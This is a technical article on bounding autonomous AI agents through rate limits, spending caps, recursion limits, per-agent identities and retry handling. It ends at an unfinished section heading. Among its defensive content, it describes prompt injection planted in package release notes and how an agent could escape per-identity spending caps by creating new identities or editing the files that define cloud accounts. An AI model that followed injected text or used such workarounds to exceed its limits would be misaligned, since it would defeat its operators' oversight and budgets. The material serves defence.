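# Limits on autonomous agents: request rates, recursion, spending and least authority

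## Agents, their loops and what can be limited

An autonomous agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until it stops or is interrupted. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools in a loop on behalf of a user. The tools are ordinary programs such as file editors, web browsers, test runners and mail clients. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex CLI use them to edit repositories and run commands on a developer's machine, and personal assistants use them to read messages and act on people's accounts.

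An agent's model decides how the work proceeds, so the agent can make far more calls than its operator expected, start further agents, run up a bill, and access anything its credentials (the keys and access tokens it presents to other services) allow. Operators limit agents mostly with rate limits, quotas and access rules, which all predate language models. These tools fit agents badly in some ways because nobody specified the sequence of actions beforehand.

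### One turn of the loop

An agent might be given the task of updating a web shop's software dependencies, the packages of other people's code that the shop's own code relies on, while keeping the tests passing. The program around the model combines standing instructions, the task and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with text that includes a tool call, such as the name of a file-reading tool and the path of the file that lists the shop's packages.

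The model only produces text, so nothing has happened to any file at this point. The surrounding program reads the tool call from the reply, runs the tool and adds the output to the history. Then it sends the longer history to the model, whose next reply may request the release notes of a payment library, and so on. A step is one model call together with the tool calls it requests. A run is everything that happens for one task, from the first model call to the last.

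Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a small coding agent called Ark to show how such agents work. Its loop is 18 lines long. On each pass, it gets one tool request from the model. If the request is "finish", the loop returns the proposed changes and ends; otherwise local code runs the tool and stores the request with the tool's output. After a maximum number of passes, the loop stops with an error. The model keeps nothing between calls, so Ark sends the instructions, the task, a summary of its progress and the four latest passes with every call. Many agents resend the entire history instead, which affects the bill. Valente compared Ark with two much larger coding agents, Codex CLI and OpenCode, and found the same model-driven loop in both.

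### Why nobody knows the length of a run in advance

A conventional program branches too, but someone can read all its branches before it starts. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed program to analyse, because the model in effect writes one as the agent runs. In the web shop, a new version of a date library may pass the tests at once. A new version of the payment library may have renamed a function, and then the agent has to find and edit every call to it, run the tests again and read the errors, some of which appear only after it has fixed others. Which of these happens depends on files and web pages that the agent has not yet read, and on chance, since the same prompt can produce different replies.

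On small, tidy tasks the variation is modest. Valente gave Ark ten maintenance tasks on a miniature e-commerce application, and Ark needed 6 to 10 tool calls for each, though he ran each task only once. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. For the same model and problem, the most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest. At the extreme, runs of one task differed thirtyfold in model tokens, the units of text by which providers bill. Accuracy levelled off as cost rose, and the expensive runs contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files.

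The models were also poor at forecasting their own consumption. Bai and colleagues let each model inspect a problem and estimate its consumption before starting work. The estimates correlated with actual consumption at 0.39 at best, and every model tended to underestimate.

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, reports more encouraging results. He made 2,700 runs with one model, Kimi K3, on five tasks from the same benchmark, and found that the cost of repeating an identical setting typically varied by a factor of 1.34. Estimates for an unseen task, based only on the other four, had a median error of 161%. One trial run costing 11 cents cut the error to 36%. That is accurate enough for planning a budget, but the estimate is not an upper bound, since it must be multiplied by 1.9 to cover the true cost in nine settings out of ten. The tasks were also mostly easy for Kimi K3, which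 solved four of the five at least 98% of the time, whereas Bai and colleagues found that models generally spend more on problems they fail to solve.

Nothing in the loop guarantees that a run ends. In the usual design, which *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) sets out in a few lines of code, a reply without a tool call ends the task, so stopping depends on the model's output. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) also stops after three failed attempts to recover from an error or after a maximum number of iterations, and the surrounding program keeps both counts. Its developers later added a detector for repeated identical calls, after seeing agents keep trying to read a file that did not exist.

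Some projects lack any such backstop. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned 6,549 agent repositories for loops that can repeat costly operations without an effective bound, and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects. One of them ends only when the model replies without requesting another web search, and each search lengthens the history that goes into the next call. The 47 projects are less than 1% of the sample, but the true share is probably higher because the scanner finds only faults that are visible in the structure of the code. It misses agents that repeat themselves because of the content they process.

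### Four things to bound

An operator can limit an agent's request rate, total cost, recursion and reach from outside the model. Each limit leaves some risks that another has to cover.

A rate limit restricts use per unit of time, for instance to one request a second. It protects the service receiving the requests and gives people time to notice that something is wrong. It doesn't cap the total number of requests, so an agent can loop all weekend at a permitted rate without triggering it.

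A spending cap limits the total cost of a run or a day by blocking further calls once the sum reaches a set amount. An alert at the same amount only sends a message. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. But a cap doesn't limit how fast agents spend, so many agents working in parallel can use it up within minutes. It also doesn't limit the harm a call can do, since deleting the shop's order database may cost no more than reading a file.

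Recursion occurs when an agent starts sub-agents, which do part of its task and may start sub-agents of their own. The operator can limit the number of steps in a loop, the number of sub-agents that one agent starts (the fan-out) and the number of delegations between the first agent and the last (the recursion depth). Together, these limits make the number of steps in a run finite. They do not limit the size of a step, which may include a short prompt or a very long test log, or prevent a scheduler from launching the same run again a minute later.

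An agent's reach is the set of files, databases and services it can affect, either with its own permissions or through another program that acts for it. Narrowing that reach limits the damage a single bad action can do, which a cap on requests, recursion or spending does not. But an agent that can open only one repository can still read it ten thousand times at its operator's expense, or fill it with broken code.

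### A request and a limit

The easiest way to impose any of these limits is to write it into the prompt, for example by telling the agent to stop after 50 steps, spend no more than $20, or leave the order database alone. Models often comply, but a prompt can't enforce a limit, because compliance depends on the model that the limit is supposed to restrain.

Some agents exhaust their budget even when they have been told what it is. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), the prompt stated a budget and the surrounding program terminated any run that exhausted it. The experimenters then turned off the termination but left the budget in the prompt. Some agents now delivered substantially better solutions, so poor budget tracking had been part of their problem. Other agents did badly without reaching the budget.

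Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues explain in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) that the agent acts on this text with its user's authority, so whoever plants it needs no access of their own.

The dependency agent is an easy target because every package comes with release notes written by strangers. The agent cannot ignore every instruction in what it reads, because some text is meant to change its behaviour. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of tool documentation. Warnings in the prompt help with some models and not with others. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that in 25 of 509 executions, models called a claim forged and then acted on it in the same response, while Gemini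 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 held back after detecting the forgery. An operator who changes models could therefore lose that defence even if the code stays the same.

A limit in the full sense needs an enforcement point, a component outside the model that admits or refuses each call. For example, the surrounding program can count steps and make no model call after the fiftieth, whatever the model outputs. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, grade the constraints in agent programs by what can break them. A constraint that exists only in the prompt fails whenever the model errs or injected text overrides it. A constraint checked by code fails only if the check has a bug. The strongest kind removes the means of breaking it, so an agent with no delete tool and no other way to delete cannot delete anything.

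Weng and colleagues examined 40 open-source agent systems and found that 67% of the constraints on the prompt itself were only requests, which no code enforced. Code could easily have checked 268 of these. For example, TradingAgents, a financial agent, tells its model to choose at most eight indicators, but its code never counts them.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion using Anderson's criteria, an older test from operating-system security for a component that guards access. The component must be impossible to bypass, impossible to tamper with, and possible to verify. Rules in a prompt fail all three criteria because the model can fail to follow them, later text can override them, and testing can't cover every input. A high success rate isn't enough, because an attacker can keep trying until a refusal fails.

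Rules need to be moved into code, but many code checks are bad. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional check that uses a model to judge whether a tool call complies with a policy. Weng and colleagues found that five of its six return paths allow the call, including the paths for an empty reply, an unreadable reply and a failed request. Li and colleagues found access checks placed in individual tools, so an agent can use the command line to make a file write that the file tool refuses. Such a bypass violates a condition of the formal result in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), which proves that a monitor can hold an agent to its rules without any assumption about how the model behaves, provided that the monitor intercepts the relevant effects and identifies them correctly.

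It also matters where a limit is enforced. Surapani and colleagues distinguish six enforcement points, from a guard beside the model to the access check in the service that receives the call. A guard near the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check near the resource is harder to bypass but often has only the credential to go by. A sandbox can stop a command that wipes the disk, but it can't be used to determine whether the task called for a particular email. The purpose of a call hardly matters when counting requests or dollars, so a gateway that every model call must pass through is a good place to count them. Limiting what an agent can reach is harder because the right limit depends on the task.

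### Settings for the dependency agent

The web shop's agent runs under a service identity, an account that a program uses to prove its identity. The account belongs to a project, a named group of identities and resources that share limits and a bill. Some providers call this a "workspace". The operator has chosen the following settings.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| First prompt | 10,000 model tokens |
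| Added to the prompt by each step | 2,000 model tokens |
| Price of input | $4 per million model tokens |
| Maximum number of steps | 50 |
| Sub-agents | 3 per agent, to recursion depth 2 |
| Rate limit | 1 request a second, with bursts of 20 |
| Spending cap per run | $20 |
| Spending cap per service identity | $60 a day |
| Spending cap per project | $200 a day |

The price is an assumption that leaves out the model's output and the discount providers give on cached input, both of which affect real bills. In Smékal's runs, output accounted for 2.7% of the model tokens but about half of the cost, so the example's dollar figures show how costs grow but don't predict an actual bill. The table has no row for reach because reach can't be expressed as a single number. It depends on which credentials the agent holds and what each one gives access to.

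## Service identities and projects as the units that limits attach to

The dependency agent's cap of $60 a day applies to a service identity, so it works as intended only if no one else uses that identity. Many agents don't have an identity to themselves. The US standards agency NIST describes two common shortcuts in *Back to the Future* (2026). Developers give an agent a long-lived key, or they let it use a person's login.

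### One key for five agents

Suppose the web shop runs five agents, which update dependencies, answer customers, write product descriptions, check invoices and compile sales reports. All five use the same API key, a fixed secret string that gives access to the model provider's service. If the provider counts requests per key, a limit of one request a second covers all five agents together. When the dependency agent gets stuck and retries a failing call every second, it uses the whole allowance, and customers wait for replies even though the agent that answers them is working properly. The operator can't lower the limit for the dependency agent alone, because the provider doesn't count that agent's requests separately.

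When five agents share one API key, the log may show 9,000 calls overnight but not which agent made them. As NIST points out, an API key doesn't prove who is calling, since anyone who gets hold of it can use it, and such keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the shared key leaks, the operator has to revoke it, which stops all five agents until each has a new key. If the operator delays to avoid that interruption, the thief can keep using the leaked key.

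If a developer runs an agent under her own account, its requests count towards her quota and the logs attribute its file deletions to her. The agent can also reach everything she can, including the order database. If security staff suspend the account to stop the agent, they lock her out too. *Agent identity and permission management*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, warns that an agent that assumes a user's role gets that user's full permissions for the whole session, and that the audit trail no longer distinguishes the agent from the user.

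### From registration to expiry

To give the dependency agent its own identity, an administrator first registers its name, its project and the limits that apply to it. Microsoft recommends adding a named owner and a statement of purpose, so that somebody approves changes and is responsible for the agent when it misbehaves.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open framework for giving programs such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists the pair as one way to identify agents. A SPIFFE name consists of the organisation's domain and a path, so the dependency agent's path might be "agent/dependencies". The registration entry contains this name and the properties by which the platform will recognise the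 program, such as the operating-system account it runs under.

The agent then has to prove that it is the program the administrator registered. SPIRE uses attestation for this rather than a password, which someone would have to store where the agent could read it. PRECINCT's *SPIFFE/SPIRE*, the documentation of a project built on SPIRE, divides attestation into a check on the machine and a check on the program. A central server verifies the machine. A helper program on that machine then looks up which process is asking for an identity and compares its properties with the registration entry. Palo Alto Networks' *Why Cryptographically Verifiable SPIFFE Identity is Key to Scaling AI Agents* describes a version that also checks the software's digital fingerprints. Attestation identifies the program but doesn't check what it is doing, so a dependency agent that has just followed an injected instruction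 in a release note still passes.

If the properties match, the helper gives the agent a short-lived certificate locally, so the agent needs no network call to obtain it. The certificates in Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) last one hour and renew automatically. The program around the model holds the certificate and its private key, and the model doesn't need access to either.

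Many services expect an access token instead of a certificate. An access token is a credential, unrelated to the model tokens that are billed, and anyone who copies an ordinary one can use it. *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's design from the network company Cloudflare, ties each access token to a second key that stays with the surrounding program. Someone who finds the access token in a log can't use it without that key.

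When the agent makes a call, the gateway checks the signature and expiry date of its credential and looks up the limits for the name on the credential and for its project. It then admits or refuses the call and writes a log entry. Microsoft wants the entry to include the agent's identity and role, the resource, the action, the time, any user the agent was acting for, and an identifier linking the call to related calls in other systems. Silverlock would also record whether the call read, created, changed or deleted data, since an agent that read ten thousand records poses a different problem from one that changed them. These entries have to come from the gateway or another component outside the model, because injected text can distort a model's account of its own actions.

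The certificate expires after an hour. An operator can stop the agent by deleting its registration, but the agent keeps its access until the current certificate expires. That may be too slow in an emergency, so the gateway should also be able to refuse the identity at once, and Microsoft advises operators to practise this before they need it. Expiry also limits the damage from theft, whereas a thief with a static key can keep using it until somebody notices. At the example's rate of one request a second, a thief who copies both the certificate and its private key can make roughly 3,600 requests before the certificate expires, and these count towards the agent's $60.

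An agent's identity should outlast its credentials. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity data should be temporary or fixed, and a daily cap is one reason to keep it fixed. If every run got a new identity, the dependency agent could spend the full $20 on each of ten runs in a day without any identity approaching the $60 daily cap, and only the project cap would stop the eleventh. With one lasting identity, the agent has to stop after three runs at $20 each. Microsoft recommends a stable identity with time limits on access tokens and extra privileges. Silverlock's design issues a credential for each task, but the credential also names the agent, so a daily counter can still attach to that name.

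### Acting for a user and acting alone

The dependency agent acts alone when it runs on its nightly schedule, but acts for a developer when she asks it to update the payment library. AWS distinguishes the same two patterns and says that when an agent acts for a user, the user's permissions must limit what it does.

Access tokens can show the difference. OAuth is the usual standard for granting programs access to online services, and *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a program trades one access token for another. In the kind of exchange the paper calls delegation, the dependency agent's program sends the authorization server a "subject token", which identifies the developer, and an "actor token", which identifies the agent. The server checks both against its policy. It can then issue an access token that names the developer as the subject and the agent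 as the actor, and that works only for particular services and operations.

A request that contains only the subject token can produce impersonation but not delegation. The new access token identifies the developer to the receiving service and doesn't show that an agent is involved. This is safer than lending out her login, because the access token can be narrow and short-lived, but the agent's calls are still added to her counters and logged under her name. With delegation, the gateway can add the calls to the agent's counter and use the developer's name to check permissions.

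Under the standard, an exchange creates no lasting link between the old access token and the new one, so revoking the developer's token doesn't automatically revoke the agent's. A short lifetime limits how long the agent's token remains usable, and the token in one of the standard's examples expires after a minute. When a task passes through several programs, the token can list all of them, but Jones and colleagues require services to ignore the earlier ones when deciding on access. The list is useful to investigators, but operators need further measures to narrow access from one agent to the next.

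Services also record these relationships inconsistently. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft standard from April, that existing specifications supply the parts but no consistent way to represent who is acting for whom. One service may therefore log the agent while another logs only the developer.

### What is available now

Cloud providers already offer much of this. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity, an AWS service, keeps a central register of agents, issues their access tokens and stores their secrets. When an agent acts for a user, it can put the user's identity into the access token without handing over the user's credentials. Separate organisation-wide policies help stop agents from assuming roles meant for people. AWS ranks an organisation's practice on five levels, with shared keys on the lowest and a dedicated role for each agent on the next.

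Software build pipelines have also been moving from stored credentials to identities issued at run time. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025) describes how they can do this with SPIFFE. A dependency agent may well run in such a pipeline and could use its existing identity system.

NIST is still developing its guidance on agent identity. Its February concept paper drew more than 600 responses, and in October *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, under these principles each agent is an accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten, and it has yet to publish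 a practice guide with worked examples. Separately, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting access tokens from misuse.

AWS, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks all sell identity products, so their advice calls for some caution, but NIST does not sell them and also concludes that agents need their own identities. This is harder to put into practice for agents that belong to the public. A shop can register its own agents, but if a customer's agent logs in with the customer's password, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. NIST describes work on credentials for such agents as at an early stage.

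The questions in the concept paper cover how to identify agents, what they may access and how to log their actions, but not how much they may spend. An operator can attach a spending limit to an agent's identity, but still has to decide how the limits combine.

### Four limits on one call

A call should pass only if the run, the identity, the project and the organisation all have room for it. The room at each level is its cap minus what has already gone, so for a call with estimated cost *c* the condition is:

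*c* ≤ min(room of run, room of identity, room of project, room of organisation)

If the call passes, the gateway subtracts its cost at all four levels. For example, the dependency agent might be in its fourth run of the day while the organisation's cap, which covers several projects, is far from used up.

| Level | Cap | Spent | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current run | $20 | $14 | $6 |
| Service identity, today | $60 | $51 | $9 |
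| Project, today | $200 | $188 | $12 |

A 40-cent call passes. The current run can spend $6 in all before it hits its own cap. A scheduler could then start another run, but that run could spend only $3 before hitting the identity's cap. By then the project would have $3 left for the other four agents.

A single spending cap would miss some kinds of overspending. The run cap stops an agent that loops, but not a scheduler that keeps launching new runs. The cap on the service identity stops the scheduler. The project cap limits the combined spending of agents that are each within their own limits, and the organisation cap does the same for projects. Rate limits can be nested in the same way.

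When the gateway refuses a call, it should report which level's limit the call would have exceeded. An operator who sees only "limit reached" can't tell whether the dependency agent has been looping or another agent has used up the project's budget.

### Five caps of $60 under a cap of $200

The web shop's five agents have caps of $60 each, which add up to $300, but the project may spend only $200. The operator has overcommitted the budget by half. Each agent can spend at most $60, and it will get less if the others have already spent more than $140.

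The dependency agent starts at night, after the other four have worked all day. If each of them has spent $50, the project has reached its $200 limit and the dependency agent can't make its first call, even though it has spent nothing and no agent has exceeded a limit.

An agent can be sure of getting the project cap minus the caps of all the other agents, or zero if the result is negative. With a project cap of $200 and five agents capped at $60 each, that is $200 − $240, so no agent is guaranteed anything. With four agents, each would be guaranteed $200 − $180 = $20, enough for one full run. With three, the result would be $80, so each agent could always reach its $60 cap.

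The operator could remove the problem by lowering each cap to $40, but the dependency agent could then complete only two full runs a day, even when the other agents were idle. If each agent normally spends about $30, the five together spend $150, and the higher caps let one of them spend more than usual on a given day. This is useful because agent costs vary, even between runs of the same task.

Overcommitment works as long as the agents' expensive days don't coincide, but a single fault can make several agents busy at once. If an update breaks the shop's checkout, customers write to the support agent, the invoice agent finds orders that don't match, and the dependency agent has to track down the faulty package. So the project is most likely to run out of money when the shop most needs its agents.

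As a compromise, the operator could reserve $25 a day for each agent, or $125 in total, and leave $75 in a common pool, with the $60 caps still in force. Every agent could then afford at least one full run. Two agents could reach $60 on the same day by drawing $35 each from the pool, which would leave $5 in it. But reserved money can go unused. If two agents do nothing all day, $50 sits idle while the gateway may be refusing calls from the others. The operator might prefer to give the support agent a separate project with its own budget, because customers notice its failures immediately.

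### When an agent can create identities

A cap on each identity restrains an agent only if the agent can't obtain more identities. With ten identities, the dependency agent could spend $600 a day and send ten requests a second while every counter showed normal use. If limits attach to keys, the agent can get a second allowance by obtaining a second key for the same identity. Limits should therefore attach to the identity, with all its keys sharing one counter.

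The project cap limits the total bill even if an agent creates more identities. Three identities could spend $60 each and a fourth $20 before the project reached $200 and the gateway refused all of them. But the other agents in the project would then have no budget left. And if the agent could also create projects, each new one would let it spend another $200. The cap has to cover a group that the agent can neither leave nor create more of, which in that case is the whole organisation.

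The operator should also deny the agent permission to create identities, keys and projects. Even then, the agent may be able to get another program to create them. For example, the dependency agent edits a code repository. If that repository also contains the files that define the shop's cloud accounts, and a pipeline applies changes to those files automatically, the agent can create an identity by editing a file. To prevent this, the operator can keep those files in a repository the agent can't change, or require a person to approve each edit. NIST also warns that agents may find and use old credentials that nobody has retired. An operator can easily overlook such workarounds, so the group still needs a cap even when the agent has no permission to create anything.

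Sub-agents are a good reason for having many identities, since separate names make the log easier to read. The dependency agent may start three sub-agents, and each of those may start three more, making 13 agents including the first. If each had its own $60 allowance, together they could spend $780 a day, subject to the project cap. They can have separate names while their spending counts towards the first agent's run and identity, so the original $20 and $60 limits still apply. Silverlock handles access similarly, with one ceiling over all the work in a run.

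## Limiting the rate of requests

The dependency agent may send one request a second, with bursts of up to 20. Gateways commonly enforce limits like this with a token bucket, an algorithm from network engineering. Its "tokens" are unrelated to model tokens or access tokens, so "credits" is a clearer name for them.

### The token bucket

Each service identity has a bucket that holds at most *b* credits and gains *r* credits a second until it is full. Every request uses one credit. For the dependency agent, *b* is 20 and *r* is 1.

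The gateway doesn't need a clock that adds credits every second. It stores two numbers per identity: the credits *c* left after the last request, and the time *t*₀ of that request. When a new request arrives at time *t*, the gateway takes these steps:

1. It adds the credits earned since the last request, setting *c* to the smaller of *b* and *c* + *r*(*t* − *t*₀).
2. It sets *t*₀ to *t*.
3. If *c* is at least 1, it subtracts 1 and admits the request.
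4. If *c* is below 1, it refuses the request and reports that the next credit is due in (1 − *c*)/*r* seconds.

If the agent has been idle and then sends 25 requests at once, the gateway admits 20 and refuses 5. Half a second later the bucket holds half a credit, so the gateway refuses another request and returns a wait time of half a second. An agent that keeps sending as fast as it can gets one request through each second. If it pauses for 20 seconds, the bucket is full again.

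At the start of any period of *T* seconds, the bucket holds at most *b* credits, and at most *rT* more arrive during the period. Since each admitted request uses one credit, the gateway can admit at most *b* + *rT* requests, however the agent behaves. For the dependency agent, this limit is 20 + 3,600 = 3,620 requests in an hour. Aboul-Magd, in *T-Spec Examples for Audio-Video Bridging*, gives the same bound for network traffic measured in bytes.

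Aboul-Magd also combines this bound with a limit on the peak rate. The web shop could do this by requiring each request to also take a credit from a second bucket, which holds 5 credits and gains 5 a second. A burst of 20 requests would then take three seconds, which is easier for a small package server to handle.

### Fixed and sliding windows

A simpler method counts the requests in each calendar minute and resets the counter when the next minute starts. With a limit of 60 a minute, an agent can still send 120 requests in two seconds, 60 in the last second of one minute and 60 in the first second of the next.

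To avoid this, the gateway can store a timestamp for every request and count those from the last 60 seconds. The count is exact, but a limit of 3,600 requests an hour means storing and checking up to 3,600 timestamps for each identity. Desgats writes in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* that Cloudflare found this too resource-intensive for its network and chose an approximation that needs only two counters. If a client made 42 requests in the previous minute and has made 18 in the first 15 seconds of the current one, three quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds. The estimate is therefore 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under a limit of 50.

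The estimate assumes that the client spread its earlier requests evenly. Cloudflare checked 400 million requests from 270,000 sources and found that the method had wrongly admitted or refused 0.003% of them. But that was ordinary web traffic in 2017, and agents may be less regular. If the limit is 50 requests a minute, a client that sends 50 in the last second of one minute can gradually send almost 50 more over the next, because the burst counts for less as time passes. The client can therefore still send nearly double the limit within 60 seconds.

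Long windows can instead cause long lockouts. *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates* (Frank, 2025) describes how Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites, used to set most of its limits per week. A subscriber's software could use up the week's allowance in moments by repeating one request, locking the subscriber out for days. An agent stuck in a loop could easily lock out its operator in the same way.

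Let's Encrypt switched to the generic cell rate algorithm, which stores one time per client, called the theoretical arrival time. This is when the next request would be due if requests came at a steady rate. To give the dependency agent its usual limit, the gateway would admit a request if the stored time is no more than 19 seconds ahead of the current time. It would then set the stored time to one second after its old value or the current time, whichever is later. Twenty requests at once push the stored time 20 seconds ahead, so the agent must wait a second before the twenty-first. The algorithm admits exactly the same requests as the token bucket and stores half as much. Let's Encrypt has kept more than 30 million of these times at once without noticeable slowing.

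The size of the bucket matters as much as the choice of algorithm. With a bucket of 20 credits, the dependency agent can send at most 80 requests in a minute, but with 60 credits it could send up to 120, as many as a fixed window allows across the boundary between two windows.

### Model tokens and calls in progress

The dependency agent's first call contains 10,000 model tokens and its fiftieth contains 108,000, yet each counts as one request. Model providers therefore limit model tokens too, and some count input and output separately. A model can process the parts of a prompt together but has to generate its output one model token at a time, so input and output use the hardware differently. The provider can also estimate the input's length before a call starts, but learns the output's length only as the model produces it.

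Providers handle this uncertainty differently. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company estimates input at the start of a request, corrects the estimate during the request, and counts output as the model generates it. The maximum output length set by the caller does not affect this count. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, the company counts either that maximum or the estimated size of the request against the limit, whichever is larger. An agent that routinely sets the maximum far higher than it needs can therefore reach its OpenAI limit even when replies are short.

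Caching also lets an agent make more requests within these limits. At one request a second, prompts of 108,000 model tokens total about 6.5 million a minute. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 2 million for Claude Opus 5.5, which would hold the dependency agent to about 18 such calls a minute. But Anthropic doesn't count input read from its cache toward the limit, and an agent resends almost the same history at every step. If only the newest 2,000 model tokens of each prompt are uncached, a minute of calls counts as 120,000, and the limit no longer slows the agent. Anthropic still bills for cached input, but at a lower price.

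Capping requests or model tokens per minute does not cap how many calls are in progress at once. On average, that number is the arrival rate multiplied by the duration of a call. If the shop's test suite takes five minutes and the agents start one test run a second, 300 runs will soon be competing for the same machines, even though the agents have stayed within the rate limit.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a service with 1,000 worker threads that receives 1,000 requests a second. Each request normally takes a tenth of a second, so 100 threads are busy. Then 5% of requests start to hang until they reach a 100-second deadline. The hanging requests alone would need 5,000 threads, so about 80% of all requests fail, although the request rate has not changed. Google suggests that a service could limit each client to a quarter of its threads.

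To limit concurrency, the gateway adds one to a counter when a call starts, subtracts one when it ends, and refuses new calls while the counter is at its maximum. It also needs a timeout, or a crashed agent's call could stay in the count forever.

A concurrency limit can slow a run as well. If a model call takes ten seconds, one agent waiting for each reply makes only six calls a minute. Ten agents working in parallel would make one call a second, and the dependency agent's tree of 13 could reach that rate. A limit of four calls in progress would hold the tree to about 1,440 calls an hour.

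### Counting across several servers

A busy gateway may run on several servers. If four servers each keep their own bucket for the dependency agent, the agent can send four times as many requests as intended. Giving each server a quarter of the credits and a quarter of the refill rate restores the limit, but a server that receives most of the agent's requests will refuse some while the others still have unused credits.

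The servers can instead share one bucket, kept in a database. Each server must then read and update the bucket in a single indivisible operation, because otherwise two servers could both read the last credit and both admit a request. Let's Encrypt uses Redis, a fast in-memory database that supports such operations.

Checking a shared database adds a short delay to every request. Cloudflare avoided this by counting requests in the background, separately in each of its data centres. When a client exceeds its limit, the system stores a block that the servers in that data centre check before admitting further requests. Requests that arrive before the block appears get through, so if the block takes half a second to appear, a client sending 100 requests a second gets about 50 extra. Allowing extra requests to avoid the delay made sense for web pages, but a model call often takes several seconds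 and can cost 43 cents, so an exact count is well worth a few milliseconds.

### What the providers limit

In late 2026 the three large American providers set their limits at these levels:

| Provider | Level | Quantities limited |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Organisation, with optional lower limits per workspace | Requests, input and output model tokens per minute |
| OpenAI | Organisation and project | Requests and model tokens, per minute and per day |
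| Google | Project | Requests and input model tokens per minute; requests per day; for some accounts, dollars per ten minutes |

All three count usage above the level of the individual key, so if the shop's five agents share a project, they share one allowance even with separate keys. To hold only the dependency agent to one request a second, the operator can run its own gateway or, where the provider allows custom limits, give the agent its own project or workspace. Anthropic's *Rate Limits API* excludes the default workspace from custom limits, so the agent would need a different workspace there.

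The providers' own limits are much too high to restrain one agent. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Opus 5.5, about 67 times the dependency agent's rate, and the highest standard tier allows 13,000. Providers also tend to raise the limits as a customer spends more. OpenAI and Google do this automatically, so a month of overspending could raise the customer's limits.

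A provider may still refuse a burst that the shop's gateway admits. Anthropic uses a token bucket and warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. OpenAI also limits how quickly traffic grows. Above a million input model tokens a minute, it advises customers to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, so going from one million to five million takes about an hour. An operator who launches every agent at midnight could therefore have requests refused even though the total is within the published limits.

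Google's spending limit protects an operator's budget most directly. Depending on their billing history, customers on its lowest paid tier may spend at most $10 in any ten minutes, and those on the two higher tiers at most $200. These limits equal $60 and $1,200 an hour.

### Refusals and retries

A service that refuses a request for exceeding a rate limit normally answers with HTTP status 429, "Too Many Requests". It may add a Retry-After header giving the number of seconds to wait. The gateway could instead hold the request until a credit becomes available. Network engineers call this shaping, as opposed to policing, which drops the request. Shaping needs somewhere to store the waiting requests, as the textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* points out.

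The program around the model should handle a 429 error itself. If it passes the error to the model as a tool result, it has to make another model call just to determine that the agent should wait.

Some refusals aren't worth retrying. Anthropic also uses status 429 when an organisation reaches its monthly spending cap. That response has no Retry-After header, and retries fail until access resumes, which may be weeks later. At OpenAI, failed requests count towards the per-minute limit, so a program that keeps resending can prolong its lockout.

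If a temporary refusal comes without a waiting time, the usual method is exponential backoff. The program doubles its wait after each failure, up to a maximum, and gives up after a set number of attempts. When 13 agents receive a refusal at the same moment and all wait exactly two seconds, though, they collide again. The program should therefore choose the wait at random. One common rule, after the *k*th failure, is:

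wait = a random time between 0 and min(*m*, *a* × 2*ᵏ*)

Here *a* is a base delay, such as one second, and *m* is the longest wait the operator accepts. When the service does specify a waiting time, OpenAI recommends treating it as a minimum and adding a small random delay.

Retries multiply when several layers of software make them independently. In Google's example, three layers sit above an overloaded database and each makes up to four attempts, so one user action can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to the database. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes five layers with three attempts each, which multiply the load by 243.

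An agent's model adds another layer of retries. Suppose the package registry is down. The library that contacts it tries four times per call, the tool calls the library four times, and the model calls the tool four times because it keeps returning an error. The registry receives 64 requests for one file, but the agent's history shows only four tool calls. Such loops are also a recorded cause of budget overruns.

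AWS usually prefers to retry at a single layer. Its software libraries also limit retries with a token bucket. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, each retry uses credits and successful requests replenish them, so a client stops retrying when failures persist. Google suggests a fixed allowance, such as 60 retries a minute for a whole process.

Retrying can also repeat an action that has already succeeded because, as AWS explains, a request that times out may still have taken effect. If the dependency agent asks the code host to open a pull request and the reply gets lost, a retry may open a second one. The service can prevent this by accepting a unique identifier with each request and ignoring any request that repeats an identifier.

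### An hour at the permitted rate

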